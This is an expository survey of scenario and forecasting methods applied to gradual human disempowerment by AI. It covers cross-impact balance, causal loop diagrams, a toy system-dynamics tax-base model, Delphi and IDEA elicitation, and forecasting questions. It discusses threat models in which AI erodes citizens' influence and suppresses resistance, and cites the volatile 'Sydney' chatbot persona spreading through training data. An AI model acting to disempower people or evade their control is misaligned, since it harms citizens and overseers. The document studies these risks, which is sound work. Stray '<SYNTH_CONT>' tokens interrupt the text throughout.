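A morphological grid, like a two-axis grid, doesn't explain how any of its outcomes would come about. Ritchey stresses that the pairwise comparison concerns only whether two states can coexist and implies nothing about causes.

Cross-impact balance does include causes, but its rule selects combinations that are under no pressure to change. A slow risk unfolds mostly in combinations that are under such pressure, and a country can spend 30 years in one. In the first years after office work is automated in the tax-base example, AI might already do most paid work while taxes on work still supply most revenue and citizens still have influence. This combination fails the consistency test, so a study that kept only consistent scenarios would discard the period in which people could still act.

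Weimer-Jehle describes a procedure that moves from one combination of driver states to another. The analyst starts with any combination, switches every driver to its highest-scoring state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example of the five people, the procedure turns an inconsistent starting combination into a consistent scenario after five rounds.

The procedure never settles if it starts from the transitional period in the tax-base example. The scores favour people doing the work again, AI profits supplying the revenue, and citizens losing their influence. Switching all three at once produces the complete opposite of the starting point, and the next round switches them all back, a cycle that no country would follow.

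The result makes more sense if one driver changes before the others. If the government moves quickly to tax AI profits, it has a reason to protect AI. AI then keeps doing most of the work, citizens lose their influence, and the country reaches the tax-base end-state. But voters may want limits on AI while the government still needs taxes on wages. If they restrict AI before the tax system changes, work changes first and the country returns to the present arrangement.

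The same scores can therefore lead to disempowerment or away from it, depending on whether tax law or the use of AI changes faster. The matrix contains no information about speed. One version of Weimer-Jehle's procedure always adjusts the fastest inconsistent driver first, but the analyst has to rank the drivers by speed.

Ross and Ross come closer to describing a path by calculating a scenario for every fifth year from 2025 to 2050. Some of their drivers can also change at random between periods, with probabilities set by the simulated panel. In the pathway the panel selected, climate policy becomes stricter in 2045 because of one of these random changes, so the influences in the matrix don't explain the timing.

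## Causal loop diagrams and system dynamics

A causal loop diagram shows how a change can feed back on its own causes. System dynamics turns such a diagram into equations and simulates them over time to show how fast changes happen, which a cross-impact matrix leaves out.

### How to read a loop

A causal loop diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. A variable is anything that can rise or fall, such as wages or trust in the courts. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. Two short lines across an arrow mark a delay.

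In a causal loop diagram, a plus sign strictly means that a rise in the cause leaves the effect higher than it would otherwise have been (*The Young Adult Sleep model*, 2026). If wages rise in a year when parliament cuts income tax rates, revenue may still fall, but the arrow from wages to revenue keeps its plus sign because revenue would have fallen further if wages had not risen. Schaffernicht (2007), in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, reported that business students found this definition very hard to use, and concluded that only experienced modellers should draw these diagrams.

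A chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point forms a loop. The loop is reinforcing, meaning it amplifies a change, if it has an even number of minus signs (including none), and balancing, meaning it counteracts the change, if the number is odd. This is because each minus sign reverses the direction of the change, and two reversals cancel out. A bank run is a reinforcing loop with two minus signs, since withdrawals reduce the bank's reserves and lower reserves prompt more withdrawals. A thermostat's loop is balancing because it has one minus sign, from a warmer room reducing the heating.

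The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, by John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warns that people easily miscount the signs and recommends tracing a small change around the whole loop instead. Sterman also advises splitting any arrow whose sign seems to depend on circumstances. In the tax-base example, a higher tax rate on AI profits takes more from each unit of profit but may drive companies abroad, so the diagram needs both paths.

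Arrows must also represent causes, not just strong correlations. Oil money and unaccountable rulers occur together in the Gulf, but most of the ruling families held power before anyone found oil there, so the correlation alone doesn't justify an arrow from one to the other. The notation doesn't prevent people from drawing one anyway. *Long drives and red tape*, a study of rural veterans' access to doctors, acknowledges that the arrows record what the people who drew them believe.

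### What a one-way flowchart leaves out

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, drew flowcharts for six risks, including gradual loss of control. In the loss-of-control chart, capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic needs. Chin classifies this risk as non-linear, a class that includes risks with feedback loops, but the chart contains no feedback loop.

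Chin reasons that few people would want to prevent generally capable AI, so most risk management has to come later, through care over how society adopts AI and support for people's needs. In a one-way chart, those measures work equally well whenever they are introduced. But if people who lose their work also lose political influence, they may be unable to obtain those measures by the time they need them.

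Chin's historical precedent has the same gap. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another erased almost $1 trillion from American share values, and prices rebounded within half an hour. Selling triggered more selling, which is a reinforcing loop. The rebound implies that there was also a balancing loop, presumably buyers attracted by low prices. Anyone using the crash as a warning about AI should ask whether AI has a similar balancing loop.

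A lender's decision affects whether a borrower prospers, and the result enters the data behind the next decision. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) uses causal loop diagrams to represent this feedback because the standard causal graphs of statistics do not allow loops.

### The loops in gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe most of their feedback in prose. The table puts four of their arguments into loop notation.

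| Where | Loop | Minus signs |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI use →(−) training of people →(−) AI's advantage over people →(+) AI use | 2 |
| Culture | AI-made material →(+) its share of training data →(+) AI's tendency to reproduce it →(+) AI-made material | 0 |
| State | AI in the police and army →(−) risk of refusal or revolt →(−) freedom to ignore citizens →(+) AI in the police and army | 2 |
| Economy and state | AI companies' profits →(+) lobbying →(−) limits on AI →(−) AI use →(+) profits | 2 |

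All four loops are reinforcing. The economic loop can begin before AI can do the work, because people who expect a job to be automated have less reason to train for it. For the cultural loop, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later training data, and a few lines of prompting could then get models from other companies to behave similarly. The harm was small, but the persona spread partly because models reproduced it easily.

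Kulveit and colleagues also list influences in all six directions between the economy, the state and culture. For example, companies buy media outlets, governments set school curricula, and a new stigma against an industry can severely limit its ability to hire. Such a stigma could work against AI, so the links between systems can form either reinforcing or balancing loops.

One of their loops is balancing because state payments make up for wages lost to automation, but these payments also create dependence on the state. Systems thinkers call this pattern "shifting the burden". Lam describes it as a quick outside fix that relieves the symptom but creates dependence on itself and draws attention away from a slower cure.

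### Adding resistance

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her story of accumulating harms, include only feedback that worsens the risk. The payments loop is an exception, but every correction in their account fails, and the people in it do very little, which is Jedlička's main complaint.

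The most important missing loop is mobilisation. AI use causes job losses, which provoke organised protest, which brings limits on AI, which reduce its use. The loop is balancing because it has only one negative link. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, but points out that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. In a related psychological loop, people who feel that something is taking away a freedom often try to win it back.

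Uneven diffusion of AI could also create a balancing loop. European welfare states, the Chinese Communist Party and lightly regulated American companies will introduce AI at different speeds, so job losses in one country could persuade others to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite pressure, because countries that hold back may lose power to those that don't.

Jedlička's title refers to the idea that society may react to very powerful AI before it arrives, and strongly enough to redirect its development. But conflict also adds reinforcing loops. For example, people whose jobs depend on AI companies could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that grows with the industry and defends it.

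The best reply is that AI may weaken resistance even as it provokes it. AI can replace strikers and disobedient police, and it gives governments surveillance that can stop a protest before it starts. More AI use therefore reduces people's capacity to resist, which leads to fewer limits on AI and so to still more use. This loop has two negative links, so it reinforces the change that mobilisation opposes. Jedlička accepts that the self-correction that rescued earlier societies might fail against AI that is smarter than people.

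Resistance can also weaken because citizens come to accept having less influence. The Systems Thinker advises writing down the goal of every balancing loop, such as the temperature set on a thermostat, and asking what determines it. Here the goal is the amount of influence citizens consider acceptable. If each generation treats the influence it grew up with as normal, the goal falls along with the influence, and nobody sees a gap worth protesting.

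### From a diagram to equations

When a diagram includes both mobilisation and lost capacity, the signs don't show which has the larger effect. Working that out takes numbers. System dynamics, which grew out of Jay Forrester's work at MIT in the 1950s, adds them by modelling stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or drains away, like water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it does so. Halving the flow from the tap slows the rise in the water level but doesn't reverse it. Similarly, a parliament that halves the growth of AI revenue still becomes more dependent on it.

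A small model of the tax-base example needs two stocks. A is the share of state revenue that comes from AI profits, and C is citizens' influence over the state, both between 0 and 1. The model starts in 2030 with A at 0 and C at 1, and each step is one five-year parliament. All the numbers are invented.

next A = A + 0.15 + 0.10 × (1 − C) − k × C × P

next C = (C + 1 − A) / 2

AI's share grows by 15 percentage points per parliament, plus up to 10 more as citizens lose influence and companies face fewer limits. The last term in the first equation is resistance, and k is its strength. Multiplying by C makes resistance less effective as influence declines. P is the AI share citizens react to, which is the current share if there is no delay and an earlier share otherwise. Influence moves halfway towards the share of revenue that AI doesn't supply, so it can recover, unlike the capacity in Sahoo's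 model.

With k at 1 and no delay, the AI share is 15% in 2035 and influence is still complete. Over the next parliament, growth adds 15 points and resistance removes 15 (1 × 1 × 0.15), so the share stays at 15% in 2040.

| Strength of resistance (k) | Delay | AI share in 2050 | AI share in 2080 | Influence in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 63% | 100% | 2% |
| 0.6 | None | 29% | 45% | 60% |
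| 1 | None | 18% | 21% | 80% |
| 1 | 10 years | 50% | 13% | 76% |
| 1 | 15 years | 63% | 84% | 23% |

Weak resistance only postpones the outcome. With k at 0.6, the AI share passes half in about 2090 and keeps rising. Without a delay, k must exceed roughly 0.79 for the share to settle below 100%. Citizens who react ten years late bring the state back, but with the same determination and a 15-year delay they never do. Both cases have the same loop diagram, including its signs and delay mark.

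This happens because the AI share has a tipping point. With k at 1 and no delay, the share can settle at 22%, but above about 68% citizens have too little influence left to offset its growth. With the 15-year delay, the share reaches 71% by 2055, when resistance has barely begun.

The model also narrows the dispute between Jedlička and Kulveit and colleagues to whether resistance depends on influence, the C in k × C × P. Without C, and with k at 1 and no delay, the state would return to an AI share of about 17% from any starting point. The Luddites' history favours removing C in that few of them could vote and they broke looms anyway, but the government sent soldiers against them and the looms stayed, which favours keeping it. Jedlička's point about anticipation looks stronger, because people who protest before the state depends on AI shorten the delay, possibly making it negative.

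### Testing the model

Modellers first test a model's structure by checking whether each equation matches what people know about the real system. This model does badly on that test because influence depends on revenue alone. It leaves out elections, courts and strikes, although the backward analysis suggested that strikes could keep citizens powerful even in a state funded by AI profits.

Modellers then try extreme conditions to see whether the results stay physically possible. If k is 2 and the delay is ten years, the AI share falls to −25% in 2060, which is meaningless. This happens because resistance in the model keeps cutting AI revenue after it reaches zero. The share also stays below 100% only because of a manual cap. None of the runs in the table goes below zero, but a modeller would need to rewrite the resistance term before using the model for anything beyond illustration.

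The remaining kind of test compares the model's behaviour with history. Norway gets 28.8% of its tax revenue from company taxes. If AI profits permanently supplied that share, citizens' influence in the model would fall to 71%. Norwegians don't appear to have lost nearly a third of their influence over the state, so the second equation probably exaggerates the effect in an established democracy. Estimating the size of the exaggeration would require a measure of influence.

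### The record of *The Limits to Growth*

World3, the best-known system dynamics model of slow decline, can now be compared with more than fifty years of real data. It was the basis for *The Limits to Growth*, which an MIT team commissioned by the Club of Rome published in 1972. The computer model covered population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. The team wanted to understand the system's general behaviour, and wrote that their graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year.

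In the World3 model, feedback and delay cause decline. Industry spends 5% of its capital on extracting resources until nearly half of them are gone. When only a quarter remain, extraction takes 60%, which leaves much less for everything else. Pollution also damages health and harvests, possibly decades after factories release it. In the "standard run", which continued the relationships of 1900 to 1970, growth lasted into the early twenty-first century and collapse came around mid-century. Better technology alone delayed the collapse until late in the century. Adding deliberate limits on population and consumption prevented it.

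In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) tested three scenarios from *The Limits to Growth* against data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Turner also corrected the common misconception that the book had predicted collapse before 2000. Turner (2014) updated the data in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* and again found that they aligned well with the standard run.

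*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard thesis, made a later comparison using four scenarios from a newer version of World3. Branderhorst, who now publishes as Gaya Herrington, expected the standard run to fit the data best again. Instead, the closest fits were a version of that run with twice the resources, which ends in a sharp decline caused by pollution, and the technology scenario, which ends in a moderate decline. The stable scenario fitted worst, but the data were fairly close to all four.

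Branderhorst calls this close fit a testament to World3's accuracy. The fit is good evidence that the model captured several decades of growth, but much weaker evidence about decline. Several variables differ significantly between the scenarios only after 2020, so the data could not distinguish a sharp fall from a moderate one, and a few more years might reverse the ranking. A stricter test would also compare World3 with a simple extension of the trends of 1970. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) adjusted the model to newer data, which can improve the fit, but the same data can't then serve as an independent test.

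Measurement limited the comparisons too. Turner found few pollution records that covered all three decades, and had to use high and low estimates of the resources originally in the ground, even though both quantities can be measured in tonnes. World3 also treated the world as a single unit, so a similar model of disempowerment would leave out the uneven diffusion that Jedlička considers important.

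The small tax-base model has the same timing problem as World3. The runs with no resistance, a ten-year delay and a 15-year delay are identical until 2045, when AI supplies 46% of revenue and citizens have 81% of their original influence. By 2080 one run has returned to 13%, and the other two are at 84% and 100%. An analyst in 2045 with perfect data on both stocks would find all three versions fit equally well.

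## Expert elicitation and Delphi studies

The small tax-base model uses invented numbers for how fast AI revenue grows and how strongly citizens resist. Expert elicitation replaces such numbers with specialists' judgements. Researchers collect these through a fixed procedure, usually with a range to show how unsure each specialist is. The procedure matters because a senior or confident person can sway an ordinary meeting, and because most people give ranges that are too narrow.

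### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator sends every panel member the same questionnaire, and the members answer separately and give reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and invites them to revise their answers. This continues for two or more rounds, until the answers settle or meet a rule for consensus. Because the members don't know who wrote what, they can't defer to a famous colleague, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

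The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer form of Delphi that doesn't aim for consensus. Each participant researches the question, then privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Answering in these steps reduces overconfidence. The group then compares estimates and discusses the evidence, and often discovers that people have read the question differently. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the results mathematically. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to choose emerging issues, kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

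Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on questions whose answers became known later. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperature. The combined group estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and estimates improved after discussion. All eight groups followed the same protocol, so part of that improvement may have come from answering twice.

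Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test uses seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each one, an expert states a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The analyst then calculates:

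weight = calibration score × information score

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

If the true answers to 20 questions fall 1, 8, 9 and 2 across an expert's four intervals, that expert's calibration score is about 0.83. An overconfident expert whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014. The second expert would need an information score 6,000 times higher to get the same weight, so the method in effect ignores that person.

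Cooke and a colleague compared these weights with a simple average of the experts' answers. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they judged the results using the same formula and seed questions that set the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method. Hemming and colleagues cite a later review of 73 studies as evidence that weighting by performance improves group judgements.

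### Eliciting judgements about a slow risk

Cooke's method works best when the seed questions resemble the question being studied. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions, but there are no past cases of a state depending on AI profits for its revenue. An analyst could ask experts to forecast next year's company tax revenue in 20 countries, but a good score would show little about how well they can judge conditions in 2050.

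Those 20 questions would also provide less evidence than they seem to, because a world recession would lower revenue in most of the countries at once. A well-calibrated expert who didn't foresee the recession would then look badly calibrated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found in simulations that linked seed questions could cause the usual test to reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%. Calleo also estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

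The second difficulty is that there is no agreed way to recognise the outcome. One response is to ask experts to rate present conditions on a fixed scale and repeat the question for years. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, has done this since 2017. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that political scientists' average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, and had risen to 60 by July 2026, when 568 took part.

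A similar series for citizens' influence would be useful, provided researchers started it early, because people's memories of a slow change are a poor substitute for ratings made at the time. Bright Line Watch also surveys the public, and in July 2026 Democrats gave democracy in 2024 an average rating of 52, although Democrats surveyed during 2024 had given it 62. Even ratings made at the time can drift if the raters grow more pessimistic while the country stays the same.

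The third difficulty is that nobody is an expert on the whole question. A computer scientist may know when AI could do most office work but not how finance ministries behave. Researchers can split the question so that experts in each discipline estimate the conditional probability of the part they know. IDEA's discussion stage helps because political scientists can ask the computer scientists what kind of AI to assume.

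### Three versions of the tax-base question

The table turns the tax-base example into an elicitation question in three attempts.

| Version | Question | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | How likely is AI to make states less dependent on their citizens? | It names no countries, date or amount |
| Clearer | What is the probability that AI profits will supply most tax revenue in rich democracies by 2050? | "Rich democracies" could mean one, most or all of them, and revenue alone doesn't show whether citizens have lost influence |
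| Usable | Imagine 100 rich democracies in 2050 where AI does most paid work and taxes on AI companies supply 60% of revenue. In each, a party wins an election after promising a law to restrict AI that would cut revenue by a tenth. How many of the 100 governments pass the law before the next election? | It assumes the economic change, which other experts must estimate |

In the usable version, political scientists would answer a question about the behaviour of elected governments, which they study. The answer would be a count, because asking for counts reduced errors in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Each person would give a lowest number, a highest number, a best estimate and a level of confidence.

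Researchers could give a random half of the panel a second version in which every country also holds a reserve large enough to replace the lost revenue for five years. If the experts who saw the original version expected 30 governments to keep their promise and the others expected 55, the difference would be the panel's estimate of how much a reserve would help. Nobody could score either answer, because the 100 countries don't exist, but a finance ministry could use the estimate now. A large spread of answers would show that political scientists disagree about the central step of the argument.

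### A 69-year gap from wording

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) shows how much the wording of a question can matter. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another group answered a nearly identical question about every occupation, which the survey called "full automation of labor", and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

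In both questions, Grace and colleagues asked people to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the answers. They asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs would be to automate.

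The form of the answer also had a large effect. The combined forecast put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away when researchers named the year, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. The survey weighted the two forms equally, so the figure of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

The survey's questions about disempowerment have a similar problem. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median probability of 10% that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. By the conjunction rule, the second probability should be no higher than the first, since loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Neither number is much use for estimating the risk of gradual disempowerment,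 since both questions combine disempowerment with extinction.

### What panels expect AI to do to society

In 2023, the OECD asked its expert group on AI futures to rate 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it. The organisers also calculated how much members disagreed on each item. Some members thought the answers favoured familiar subjects such as AI safety. One member suggested that gradual technological change gives people more capacity to respond, but the opposite happens in most slow scenarios.

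The organisers based their draft futures on items that scored in the top 20% for importance and the top half for actionability. Harmful concentrations of power passed this filter, but it would have excluded a risk that members considered important and very hard to act on. A slow risk with no obvious remedy could easily be excluded for this reason.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) is the largest recent Delphi study. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 AI risks, each answering mainly on the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons behind them.

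The experts gave "power centralization" an average 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. The estimate for inequality and unemployment also stayed at 11% with such measures. One participant wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, creating a reinforcing loop that would be hard to reverse with technical fixes alone.

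The 18% is hard to interpret because harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy. One expert may have imagined an expensive monopoly while another imagined the end of free elections. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these levels of harm may not be equivalent, and that people may find security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change. The study also only covers the period to 2030, when the changes in the tax-base example have barely begun.

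The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. In a survey that ended in June 2026, the institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies a standard democracy index would class as authoritarian in 2040. Only China and Russia are now. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expected little change overall, but saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would have become authoritarian if AI progressed rapidly by 2030.

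That is the panel's closest result to gradual disempowerment, but the index might still class the country in the tax-base example as a democracy, because elections continue on schedule.

The next survey, which ended in July 2026, asked about the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought rapid progress would raise growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Yet most groups expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040. Many forecasters doubted that the gains would be widely shared.

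An earlier survey, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked how AI would change people in the United States over 20 years. It found that 68% of experts expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 58% expected them to become better at making difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public. If AI advice does improve people's decisions, they may be glad to hand more decisions over to AI, and could still gradually lose influence.

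### Can we trust the panel?

Panellists' estimates may converge between rounds because people learned something or because they moved towards the group's view. Hemming and colleagues could partly distinguish these explanations because they later checked whether the second estimates were closer to the truth. That check isn't yet possible for a risk in 2050, but an organiser could show half the panel only the reasons and the other half only the ratings. If those who saw only ratings converged as much as those who saw only reasons, conformity would be the more likely explanation.

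Saeri and colleagues gave everyone both. In later rounds, their survey also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, so an unchanged rating could reflect conviction or a lack of time. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. If people with unusual views leave a panel more often than others, the panel's answers converge without anyone changing their mind.

Agreement among many people is also weak evidence if they share the same biases. For n experts whose errors have a correlation of r, the average is about as accurate as that of

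n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With a correlation of only 0.1, a panel of 272 is worth about ten independent people. Recruiting more people from the same conferences and professional networks would hardly help.

Who takes part can also shift the average. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that which conference they attended significantly affected every forecast. Those at the conference on human-level AI expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public self-nomination form, and they concede that volunteers for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts. Grace and colleagues took more precautions. They described their survey vaguely in the invitation, offered $50, and checked whether the 15% who responded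 differed from those who didn't, finding no large effect.

A representative panel can still have the wrong expertise. AI researchers know how models work, but gradual disempowerment depends just as much on how parliaments, courts and voters behave. Political scientists know more about that, and researchers have checked some of their forecasts against events. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 possible setbacks for American democracy, such as deadly violence over an election result. Experts gave them a 45% chance on average, but 22% occurred.

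Specialists in American politics did best but still overestimated the chance of a setback by almost 20 percentage points. Experts from outside political science and its main subfields did only slightly better than someone who answered 50% every time.

Little measured accuracy by the average squared error, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Individual experts scored 0.20 and the panel median scored 0.17. But a forecaster who had known in advance that 22% of the events would occur, and answered 22% every time, would also have scored about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). Correcting the median for past pessimism reduced the error to 0.10. That probably overstates the gain, because Little seems to have fitted the correction to the same events used to test it.

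No such correction exists for slow AI risks. Researchers can check LEAP's forecasts of AI abilities within months. In spring 2026, for instance, the median expert expected the best AI system at the end of the year to have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. Experts who may have been too cautious about AI could still be too pessimistic about democracy, so it would be unsafe to apply a correction from one field to the other.

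### When disagreement is the useful result

Averaging a panel's answers can hide disagreement among its members, which can be the most useful thing the panel has to offer. Suppose two panels estimate how many of the 100 governments that promised to restrict AI would keep their promise, and both average 50. In the first panel, everyone answers 50 but thinks anything from 10 to 90 is plausible. In the second, half the members answer 20, half answer 80, and all of them are fairly sure. The first panel doesn't know the answer, but the second is split between two theories of how governments behave, and researchers could ask each side what evidence would change its mind.

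Sarma and colleagues consider structured disagreement more important than consensus, and say that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. All three occur in the tax-base example. Better data would help economists who disagree about how much revenue AI profits could supply, and comparing countries would help political scientists who disagree about why governments listen to citizens. Experts also disagree about whether a rich population with little influence has been harmed, which is a question of values that no evidence would settle.

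Saeri and colleagues found a similar mixture. They regard disagreements about who is vulnerable to AI risks as largely factual, and disagreements about who should be responsible for them as largely a matter of values. On these questions, they defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matching it exactly. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". A report that kept only the points of consensus would therefore omit most of the cases with a "moderately vulnerable" median.

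Organisers should try to remove disagreement that comes from wording, since two people who answer different questions haven't disagreed. If the remaining dispute is over theories or values, pressing for consensus does more harm than good. A finance minister deciding how large a reserve to build would learn more from being told that half the panel expects governments to give in, and why, than from an average that no panellist believes.

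## Turning slow trends into forecasting questions

Forecasting questions are about the real world, so forecasts can be scored, unlike a panel's estimate for 100 imaginary governments. Each question has resolution criteria, a written rule that names the source and date that will settle the answer. The rule makes forecasts easy to score, but it also makes the questions narrow. For example, a question about company tax receipts in 2030 has clear criteria but is only loosely connected to the broader question "Will citizens lose influence over the state?", which has no criteria that everyone would accept.

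J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock suggested a way to connect scenarios and forecasts in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. They considered scenarios too broad to plan with and single forecasts too narrow. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), they proposed writing several scenarios and then asking clusters of short-term questions whose answers would give an early indication of which future was emerging.

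### From a scenario to a cluster

Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, tried a simplified version of this. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how the team wrote three scenarios for 2025 and broke each into "predictors", the near-term developments that would precede it. One predictor was rising tension between the United States and China. Nobody can measure tension directly, so the team chose four metrics: trade between the two countries, one class of visa for Chinese citizens, American public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 people, mainly graduate students, had registered to forecast metrics like these.

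Foretell then compared the crowd's forecasts with a projection of past data. It divided the difference by the projection's confidence interval, which is wider for metrics that normally vary a lot, and called the result the trend departure. The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion, so the trend departure was 0.9. The average trend departure across the four metrics was 0.6, or 0.8 if trade counted for half the total and airspace for a tenth. Page and colleagues didn't combine the predictors into a score for each scenario, because choosing more weights would have added error without insight.

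Rising tension predicted two of the three scenarios, so it could not distinguish between those two. A useful cluster also needs questions whose answers differ between scenarios. One such question here was whether companies would invest more in AI research.

CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports the result in its title, but some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so a few forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

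Trend departure measures surprise, which is a more serious weakness for slow risks. Suppose the share of OECD revenue that comes from taxes on work falls by half a percentage point every year. After a few years, the projection would include the decline, the crowd's forecast would match it, and the trend departure would be zero. By 2050 the share would have fallen from 49% to under 36% without a surprising year. Analysts who study slow change should therefore also compare each forecast with the value in a fixed starting year.

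### Three questions about the tax base

In the tax-base example, the worrying change is that citizens can no longer make the state change course. This involves at least three mechanisms: a smaller share of tax revenue comes from work, the state becomes less democratic as a result, and governments stop giving way to public opposition. The table has one question for each.

| Question | What a "yes" would show | What it would not show |
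|---|---|---|
| Will personal income tax and social contributions supply less than 45% of average OECD tax revenue in 2030? | States rely less on taxes that fall mainly on work | Whether AI profits replaced them |
| If company taxes supply over 25% of British tax revenue in 2032, will the V-Dem democracy index rate Britain lower in 2037 than in 2032? | Democracy declined after the tax system changed | Whether the tax system caused the decline |
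| By the end of 2030, will the British government withdraw at least a third of the AI policies that most voters opposed in a named 2028 poll? | Opposition and reversal still go together fairly often | Whether opposition caused the reversals |

The first question could resolve misleadingly in either direction. A rise in sales taxes would push the share below 45% even if AI played no part. If citizens owned AI companies, tax on their dividends would count as personal income tax, so the share might hardly move even if the state had come to depend on AI profits.

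The question's criteria would name the edition of the OECD's revenue statistics published in 2032, since the breakdown appears about two years late. They would also fix the list of countries, because new members have lowered the average before. They should also name a substitute source. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has reviewed old long-range forecasts, warns that a government agency may no longer reliably measure a variable by the time a forecast falls due.

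A forecasting question can need a lot of detail. CSET Foretell, for example, asked about investment in private technology companies as a metric for a scenario called "Tech Companies Threaten Democracy". The question counted only deals that appeared in the Crunchbase database within 30 days of their announcement, and it resolved 30 days after the forecast period ended. In the past, 80% of new funding had appeared by then. The criteria are excellent, but start-up funding is several steps removed from a threat to democracy.

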